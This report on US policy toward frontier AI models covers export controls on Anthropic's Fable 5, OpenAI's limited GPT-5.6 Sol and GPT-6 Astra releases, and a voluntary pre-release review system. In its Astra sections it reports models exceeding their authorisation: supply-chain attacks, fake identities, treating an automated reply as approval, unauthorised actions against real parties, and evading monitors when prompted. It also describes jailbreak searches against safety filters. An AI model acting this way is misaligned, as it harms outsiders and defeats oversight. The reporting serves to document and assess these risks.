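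The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic's Fable 5* cites a White House official who said that the government had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof". CAISI and the NSA could both have contributed, with CAISI measuring the model's abilities and the NSA judging the jailbreak. Which of them assessed the risk matters because CAISI's researchers, by Anthropic's account, thought highly of the original safeguards. If they supplied the risk assessment, they must have considered the underlying model dangerous but its protections strong.

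Members of both parties were uneasy about the process. Jayapal called the enforcement ad hoc, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier models but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

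He also told Representative Ami Bera that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the president's June executive order. That order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that critics saw the action against Anthropic as a de facto licensing system. The action did not legally contradict the order, which left the department's existing powers under the 2018 Act in place. In practice, though, a developer that declines the voluntary review now has reason to fear that the department will send it a letter.

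### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did so on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Legion is an American company, based in San Jose, that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so its position closely resembled that of the customer in Toronto.

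Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it in the meantime. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes. According to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, the complaint also said that no existing export classification covers access to a hosted model, and that all frontier models can review code for flaws. Legion called the harm to its business "existential", saying it could not recover the ground it lost to competitors while Fable 5 was unavailable.

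That last claim seems exaggerated, since Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products remained on sale. But Legion did show that the order harmed an American business with no apparent connection to foreign intelligence. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg he worried about the precedent because the government could do the same to OpenAI.

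The case lasted two weeks. Legion dropped it voluntarily after the government withdrew the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the government never had to defend its reading of the law and could use it again. Other short orders may also escape review, because a company under pressure can usually negotiate faster than a court can decide. Anthropic also had good commercial reasons to cooperate.

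### Unequal treatment and retaliation

The government placed export controls only on Anthropic's two models. According to Digital Today, The Information reported the day after the order that the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on sale since April, had matched part of Mythos's performance on cybersecurity tests.

Officials replied that other models did not meet the bar Mythos had set, and that Anthropic, unlike a cooperative company, had refused to deal with the problem. Epoch AI's independent estimates give some support to the claim about the models. They put Mythos Preview further ahead of the previous trend than GPT-5.5, and Mythos 5 is slightly better still. But the ranges around those estimates overlap, and no official has said where the bar is or published results showing which models pass it.

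*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests for restricting a model. An uplift test considers how much the model adds to what is already available, while a capability test restricts any model with a sensitive capability, regardless of the alternatives. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is relevant only to the uplift test. The officials' reply about a bar fits the capability test better, but under that test they should also have restricted any other model that reached the same level, with or without a jailbreak. Hoefer notes that CAISI already tests frontier models, and that the government has not published a standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

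The charge of retaliation concerns motive. The administration was already in court over the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic when the June order came. Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company "forever". Two federal courts later disagreed about whether that exclusion was retaliation.

Neither ruling was about the June order. The judge who found retaliation could rely on what Hegseth and his negotiator had written about Anthropic when they punished it, but Hegseth's department did not issue the June letter, and his satisfaction with it does not show why Lutnick signed it. The Commerce Department also lifted the controls in under three weeks, after Anthropic changed its filter, which would be surprising if the aim had been to damage the company. On the day the department partly relaxed the order, OpenAI began a limited release of its new model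 at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only developer under pressure.

Retaliation therefore remains unproven. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger, because the government used its most severe measure against one company under a standard it never disclosed. The earlier quarrel may have made officials less patient on 12 June, when they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its models. The government could answer much of this criticism by publishing the standard and the test results for comparable models.

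### The November rule on remote access to chips

On 15 November 2026 BIS released a rule on remote access, the issue at the centre of the June dispute. The rule covers chips and servers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work.

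Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced American chips had been renting time on them in places such as Malaysia and Singapore. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre later starts serving such customers.

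The rule gives some support to the theory behind the June order, because BIS now claims some authority over a service provided through a computer. BIS had earlier advised that its rules didn't cover supplying computing power, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS even maintains that its 2023 chip controls already prohibited these rentals, which surprised companies that had thought them legal.

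But under the November rule, BIS still regulates what a recipient does with a chip that someone has shipped abroad. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that the weights of a hosted American model normally stay on servers in the United States. A foreign customer's prompt therefore involves no comparable shipment. The rule does not require a licence to prompt a model, and it does not adopt the June letter's claim that access to a model is an export.

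It also removed the 2025 control on model weights. So restricting a particular model in future would again require an individual letter, unless BIS writes a new public rule. In June, Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could write such a rule by using a temporary category on its control list and stating the technical features that make a model a concern, so that every developer would know the threshold.

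The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clearer authority over remote use of controlled items. WilmerHale reported on 18 November that the bill had some support from both parties but had not become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, the bill would not settle every question raised by the June order, because it concerns remote access to technology that is already controlled, and the government would still have to show that a model is controlled.

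## OpenAI's limited releases of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol but gave only about 20 customers access, because the Trump administration had asked it to start with a limited release. In September, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, to paying customers but limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI set both limits before the general public had either model, so it never had to withdraw a product already in use.

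### The request over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI showed officials its plans and the model's capabilities before the announcement. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, the company started with "trusted partners" at the government's request and told the government who they were. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes them as customers the administration had approved, which would mean that officials decided who got the model rather than only being told who had it. OpenAI did not name the customers, so outsiders could not check which description was right.

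The request went further than the June order in one respect, because the limit on Sol excluded almost all Americans by design, while the June order formally restricted only foreigners.

No law required OpenAI to agree, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic a letter threatening criminal penalties, and OpenAI had good reason to avoid a similar one. OpenAI said it agreed because a short preview was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

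OpenAI also wrote that such requests should not become the "long-term default", because they keep the best tools from businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It wanted a "repeatable process" for future releases, which it was developing with the administration under the president's June executive order. In early June, three weeks before OpenAI was waiting for something close to government approval, its chief executive had urged lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject required approvals before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

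#### What OpenAI and the government tested

Under its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated Sol "High" for cyber risk, below the "Critical" level. In tests on Firefox and Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, Sol was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and produced about a third as much output.

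OpenAI trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests and added safety filters that check answers as the model writes them. In higher-risk cases, the system can pause an answer while a larger model checks the conversation to determine whether to withhold it. OpenAI can also review an account's other conversations for signs of persistent misuse.

Before the preview, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the search found some and that the company used them to improve its filters. OpenAI deserves credit for finding them before launch, but the findings also show that Sol's protections, like Fable 5's, had weaknesses that determined testers could find.

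The government's own tests are much harder to assess. Quartz (2026) reports that federal agencies evaluated the model during the preview, but does not name the agencies or describe any results. Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing* quotes a general account that Altman gave CNBC on 9 July. He said officials would report a problem, and OpenAI would either fix it or argue that the behaviour was desirable. He also said that the company made "many changes" and that he found the government's technical ability impressive.

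Altman expected to face the same review again, so he had little to gain by complaining about it. He also did not list the changes, so they could have closed a serious gap or only changed the handling of a few borderline requests.

The public rollout began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) cites an Axios report that the administration approved the rollout after further testing and meetings. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, had objected in June that officials were deciding "company by company" who could use new models, with no law or oversight. The short delay did little visible harm, but her objection still applies because officials could have asked for a much longer one in the same way.

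### Astra's Critical rating

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level if it meets either of these conditions:

- It can find flaws unknown to the software's makers, of every severity, and write working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
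- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra*. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. Astra did far better than Sol on this test and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that took control of a computer when its browser opened a file.

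Outside tests broadly support the rating. The security company Irregular found large improvements over the previous model, although its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved none of the challenges in the hardest category. In December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be its hardest hacking test. Unlike AISI's earlier simulations, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Astra took control of the network's research section in every run it completed, while Sol failed every time.

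That test also had gaps. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that nobody responded to the attacks, that one important Windows defence was switched off, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI intended. UK AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what Astra can do without them, not what a paying customer could do with it.

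### The release and the government's part in it

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the model went first to organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work, and was to reach paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report, says the general version refuses advanced cyber tasks such as writing a working proof-of-concept exploit. A small group of testers could use Astra for these tasks from the start, and OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through Daybreak.

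The arrangement closely resembles Anthropic's split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it covers the kind of output that the June dispute was mainly about.

On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures mainly reflect the models' training, and filters add another layer of protection. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's training. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including cyber defence, and that it expected these interruptions to be more frequent at launch than it ultimately wanted.

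NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman confirmed the administration reviewed Astra before its release. He said of the voluntary process, "But we of course did it". The process lets officials have a model for up to 30 days, but the White House had not published the rules, and Altman did not say what the reviewers found.

There is no public sign that officials asked OpenAI to delay Astra or restrict its cyber abilities. *Path to Astra* and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attribute the delays and limits to the company's own framework, and neither mentions the federal review. The government may have influenced OpenAI privately, but the available evidence suggests that the government tested Astra and OpenAI decided who could use which abilities. Astra's limits therefore resemble Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview in April more than the staged release of Sol.

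### UK AISI's test without filters

UK AISI also tested Astra before its release. On 28 September it published a finding about what the model does without being asked in a test involving supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people install.

UK AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber filters and gave each model a difficult cybersecurity exercise in a simulation. In the simulation, earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. The exercise did not call for attacking outside software.

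Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

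OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in an earlier set of results, UK AISI saw this behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The increase from 12% to 29.2% does not show that Astra's behaviour got worse, because the two figures may come from different versions of the test.

The comparison between models also needs care because a model must both attempt an attack and have the skill to complete it, and Astra is much better at hacking than Sol. A less skilled model might try just as often and fail. Astra also frequently considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and a model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would not do otherwise.

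A real incident still suggests that UK AISI was right to worry. In an earlier evaluation, the institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with live internet access and the developers' filters off. UK AISI found that in 10 of those runs, a model acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and Sol took the other two. OpenAI pointed out that nobody had told the models exactly how they could use the internet. Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the internet access and the missing filters. Both criticisms of the setup are reasonable, but a safe model should not attack outsiders even when nobody has told it not to.

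#### What such a test can show

Testing a model without its filters can reveal its tendencies as well as its abilities, which gives officials an idea of how much the filters have to prevent. Those tendencies also matter because the developer may use the model internally with fewer restrictions.

The 29.2% figure is not an estimate of how often an ordinary customer's copy of Astra would attack someone, because UK AISI ran the exercise with the filters off. The institute noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. To measure the risk from the public product, UK AISI would have to run the same exercise with the filters on and count the attacks they stopped.

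Astra behaved better in OpenAI's own tests, which were also run with the filters off. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed a decoy nearby that they could attack to get the answer. Sol attacked the decoy in more than half of the tests, and Astra never did. But the decoy was part of the exercise's own infrastructure, while in UK AISI's test the model was tempted to attack outside software projects. Astra could have learned to avoid one kind of cheating without learning to avoid the other. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a model's lack of failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

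The system card included UK AISI's early results from the start, but the shorter safety overview left them out. The overview said that Astra was better than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". This was true in OpenAI's tests, but UK AISI had found a serious exception.

### Why filters may miss what a model does unasked

Developers mainly designed their safety filters to stop people from misusing a model. In UK AISI's exercise, the user's request was legitimate and the harm came from how the model chose to carry it out, so a filter that examined only the request would have had nothing to block.

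A filter that also checks the model's output could catch some of the steps, such as writing malicious code. Other steps, such as opening an account or commenting on a code review, look like ordinary work. The filter may not have the information to determine whether the system's owner agreed, as with a hired break-in test.

The problem is greatest for vetted security testers, because OpenAI relaxes the filters for them and they are the most likely to give Astra tasks like the one in UK AISI's test. Vetting can establish that a tester is honest, but it doesn't affect what the model does partway through a long task.

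OpenAI treats misuse by people and unauthorised action by the model as separate risks. It relies mainly on training to prevent the second, and has added a monitor that checks Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. The monitor depends partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes there better than Sol does. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI had little evidence that Astra would try this without being told to, but it acknowledged that its monitoring had become less dependable as the model had become more dangerous.

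Later in September, OpenAI withheld a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026). No government order is known to have prompted the decision. The decision suggests that OpenAI did not think filters and monitoring could make up for a model that exceeded its instructions.

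### Why Astra was treated differently from Fable 5

No export order against Astra is publicly known. "Is informed" letters are private, so the government could have sent a narrow one, but a ban as broad as the June order would have been very hard to hide. UK AISI, which lost access to Anthropic's models in June, later tested both Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was selling that successor, also rated Critical, to ChatGPT subscribers and software developers.

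Astra was probably at least as capable as the unfiltered Fable 5. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and Astra was far ahead of Sol. The model behind Fable 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. The tests differ, but their results give no reason to think the government saw Astra as the weaker model.

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known government action | Export licence requirement three days after launch | Request for a limited start | Voluntary review before launch |
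| Who went without | Everyone | Everyone except about 20 customers | Users who wanted advanced cyber features and had no special access |
| How long | 18 days | 13 days | Still in place at launch, with wider access planned |
| Changes to safeguards | Stricter cyber filter | "Many changes", unpublished | Stronger training, filters and monitoring before launch |

Earlier consultation does not fully explain the difference, because Anthropic had also consulted the government before releasing Fable 5, as Mondaq notes. The companies differed more in how they responded when officials asked them to hold back. OpenAI limited Sol before launch, while Anthropic disputed a demand to withdraw a model that customers were already using. OpenAI's choice was easier, and it had just seen the consequences a company could face for resisting. By late July Altman had also seen the proposed review rules, according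 to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, so he had a better idea of what officials would expect for Astra.

Officials also had different evidence in the two cases. In June they had Amazon's report on Fable 5's filter. No comparable report about Astra was public when OpenAI released it. This could explain why Astra caused no emergency, but it does not show that Astra's filters were stronger, because nobody has published the same tests on both. UK AISI's September finding was arguably more alarming than Amazon's, but an export ban would have been a poor response to it, because a model that attacks outsiders without being asked can do so just as easily when the customer is American.

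A change in government policy fits the autumn cases well. By then the government was operating a review system, and Anthropic had released newer versions of Fable without any reported export order. *GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post citing Axios, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "we trust Anthropic" on 1 September. If the government was treating both companies alike by September, much of the contrast between Fable 5 and Astra comes from comparing June with September.

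OpenAI received only a request about Sol, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still under an export order. Favouritism may explain the difference, given the administration's long quarrel with Anthropic and OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. Lutnick trusted Anthropic again because it had "done what we asked" and was "back on the right side", so he seems to have been judging the company's cooperation more than its filters. Two days later the Pentagon's Emil Michael repeated that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

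But the administration also delayed a product that OpenAI wanted to sell, and OpenAI did as officials asked. Officials would have treated the company in much the same way whether they were favouring it or rewarding its cooperation. If a developer on good terms with the White House refused such a request, the government's response would help show which explanation is right, but no such case has become public.

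## The US review system for new models

The government reviewed GPT-6 Astra under a voluntary system that President Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Fable 5. The executive order is public, but the White House has shared the detailed rules that followed only with the companies it briefed. Most of what outsiders know about those rules comes from unnamed people familiar with the briefings.

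### How the order came about

Trump had planned to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he did not want to impede America's lead over China, according to Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered*. David Sacks, his former AI czar, reportedly phoned him to warn that it would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* reports that the call surprised White House staff, who had thought Sacks supported the order.

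The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release. Technology companies wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes that the signed version gave the Commerce Department a consulting role, which the May draft did not.

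OpenAI's Sam Altman said the result "gets the balance right", and Google and Anthropic also welcomed it. All three responded before the Commerce Department used its export powers against Anthropic.

### What the order provides

The White House's published text covers only one danger, a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must build a classified set of tests and choose a threshold. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" if the NSA's director decides that it is above the threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

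The Commerce Department takes part only as a consultant, through the head of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, even though CAISI has experience testing models.

A developer that chooses to take part can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property;
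- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, though many press accounts describe them as a period before public release. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on 1 October would give it to the government in early September, and the public might not get it until November. The order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does, so a developer could face a delay of more than 30 days.

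The order rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence. It leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Its compulsory parts apply to the government. On 10 June, for example, CISA issued a binding directive on how civilian agencies should deal with software flaws.

### Gold Eagle

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it together.

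Project Glasswing showed that AI could find software flaws much faster than people could fix them. If several companies scan the same code, they waste effort and send the same volunteers duplicate reports. Gold Eagle is meant to divide up the scanning and check whether reported flaws are real. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that a team of government and industry engineers then decides which flaws to fix first and works on the repairs. The White House would not name the companies involved. MeriTalk's *New ‘Gold Eagle’ Platform to Fight Cyber Vulnerabilities, White House Says* reports that the platform was already taking in flaws at launch.

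Companies have no duty to report anything to Gold Eagle, and it has no authority over new models. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* notes that the main legal protections for companies sharing such information were authorised only until 30 September. Without them, a company might hesitate to tell the government about flaws in its own software.

If Gold Eagle speeds up repairs, giving defenders a model early will do more good.

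### Who gets a model early

The White House was helping to choose early users before officials had finished the rules for doing so. OpenAI had said only that it shared the names of GPT-5.6 Sol's first customers with the government, but *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) quotes a memo to staff in which Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The memo is good evidence that officials did more than receive a list.

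The White House described this work as collaboration. An official told Gold that it was developing "shared approaches" with AI companies, and the executive order disclaims any power to require approval. But the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a July Axios report that the administration had given Sol's broad launch "the green light". If OpenAI was waiting for that signal, the process differed little from one that required approval.

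By September, companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about the programme. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned in June that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies it disliked. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines officials giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not its Democratic counterpart. Neither offers evidence that officials have abused the programme in these ways. But without published criteria, a company left off the list could not tell whether officials had a security reason for excluding it.

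### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework for the review by 3 August and discussed it at the White House the next day with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also mentions a variety of smaller companies, but a source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that only a handful were in the room for the discussion.

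The White House decided not to publish it. People briefed on the framework described parts of it to Axios and Nolan.

| | The executive order | The framework, according to people briefed on it |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for cyber abilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
| Open models | No separate rule | Excluded, with no restrictions once a developer has released them |
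| What developers submit | Access to the covered model | A version as close to launch as possible |
| Time for review | Up to 30 days before release to partners | Up to 30 days before release |
| Who reviews | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from across the administration |
| Security during review | Protection against leaks and insider threats | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |

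The framework reportedly does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer would have to ask officials whether its model was covered. It is also unclear whose employees would face limits on access. Nolan interprets the rule as barring a company's own staff from freely using its model during the review. That would address a gap, since developers often use powerful models internally for weeks before releasing them. But the rule might instead limit who can handle the government's copy.

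An official defended the secrecy in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that the government does not have to "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. The executive order classifies the tests but not the framework. The government has a reasonable case for hiding the test questions and the threshold, because a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason does not apply to deadlines, definitions or the criteria for trusted partners.

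Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called officials' decision to keep the framework private "baffling". Companies that have not seen the framework may stay out of the review because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The same officials had told companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework.

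The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Some fear that customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved. Others could benefit because they can release models without waiting for the government.

In September, a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, ten weeks after the briefing, when the legal site Lawfare ran Conner (2026), *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The article lists which models the framework covers and who may read it as still open questions.

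### How the review treats safety filters

The executive order does not mention safety filters or other safeguards. The NSA's director judges a model by its cyber abilities, so a developer apparently cannot avoid the designation by adding a strong filter. The director would presumably designate both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 or neither, unless the NSA tested Fable 5 with its filters on.

The framework may give filters more weight. A covered model must reportedly pose a national security risk, and a developer could argue that a well-filtered product poses less of one. Whether officials accept that argument depends on how they define a covered model, which they have not made clear. Officials also ask for models that are almost ready to launch, which lets them test the filters customers will encounter. An earlier version might not have those filters yet.

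The government, through CAISI, has tested Fable 5's filters, and Anthropic has promised officials early access to its future filters. But those tests came out of dealings with one company, and the executive order doesn't require reviewers to repeat them for every model.

No public rule lets a developer shorten or avoid a limit by building a better filter. The order sets no passing standard and no conditions for ending a review early. A filter may still help in negotiations, since the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic tightened the cyber filter. OpenAI also changed Sol before its wider release, although it has not said how many of the changes involved filters. Both companies were also cooperating with officials in other ways, so it is hard to tell how much the technical changes mattered.

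A strong filter gives no guarantee, since Fable 5's did not prevent the June order. A developer cannot know whether spending another month on its filter would bring the launch forward.

### Whether the review is voluntary

No law punishes a developer for skipping the review, but Conner argued in his August article for the Center for American Progress that the system is "voluntary" in name only. Officials set the standard, help choose the first users and influence the launch date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, also calls the system de facto licensing. He expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than President Biden's policy.

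Lawyers have made a milder version of the same point. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage could make participation nearly mandatory. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

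The most direct evidence of a threat is that Kessler, who can restrict a company's exports, reminded Congress in July that BIS had tools to use on companies that did not follow the executive order's route. This makes it difficult to call the process purely voluntary.

Anthropic consulted officials before launching Fable 5, and its clash with the government came afterwards, over withdrawing the model. The case therefore does not show the government punishing a company for refusing a review. Developers could reasonably conclude that declining a review is dangerous and that accepting one gives them little protection.

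The system gives developers less certainty than ordinary licensing would, although "de facto licensing" is a fair name for the pressure it puts on them. A company applying for a licence can usually find out the criteria and may be able to appeal a refusal. The executive order states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

Other critics think the government has too little power. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, called the order a step in the right direction but wants officials to be able to block unacceptably dangerous models. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but objects to a president using such power without public rules or a clear route to the courts.

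On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Unlike the June order, which concerns the government's access to models, the accord concerns how companies supervise themselves.

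Five days later, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). The appointment put another national security official near the centre of AI policy. Nine days afterwards, Conner published questions about the framework that the appointment had not resolved.

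### Delay and Chinese competition

Sacks wrote on X in late May that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America", and blamed state legislatures and Washington politicians for "bureaucratic hurdles". He later defended the export order against Anthropic, a far harsher intervention than a voluntary review. The two positions are compatible if he thinks a government should act against a particular danger without making every developer wait.

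The framework partly supports his worry about China. The Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba have no reason to hand their Kimi and Qwen models to the American government. Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for such models. The review can therefore delay American products while Chinese competitors release theirs.

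It also leaves out open models, whose filters are the easiest to remove. A US review could at least have tested an open model before its release, when the developer could still withhold the weights.

A 30-day delay probably hurts a developer's sales more than its technical progress, because its researchers can keep working on the next model. The harm would be greater if Nolan is right that the company's own staff lose access during the review. Developers use their best models to help build new ones, so Sacks's argument is stronger if the limit applies to researchers.

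### Allied governments and foreign customers

The executive order has no provision for allied governments or foreign customers, such as a bank in Paris or Tokyo. It gives rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of organisations that might need early access.

In June, a reporter asked the State Department whether the new limits contradicted Pax Silica, a US effort to build a coalition of allies on AI. A representative replied that American technological dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). The reply explains why the United States might want both, but it does not assure allies that they will get a model when American companies do.

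"Tech sovereignty", the idea that countries should not have to rely on American companies, was prominent at the G7 summit that month. Axios' *AI+ Government* adds that foreign leaders know they cannot ignore the best models and depend only on their own. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is starting a programme called Cyber Shield to use frontier AI in national defence. A decision in Washington could interrupt the programme if it relies on American models.

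Foreign businesses are worried about the lack of warning. Fiona Phillips, a British lawyer, contrasts the June order with chip controls, which generally set out restrictions in advance so that companies can plan their contracts. In SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, she and several technology executives describe the sudden loss of a model as a business risk. One executive, Mayur Upadhyaya of APIContext, recommends treating an AI model as an outside dependency, much like a cloud provider.

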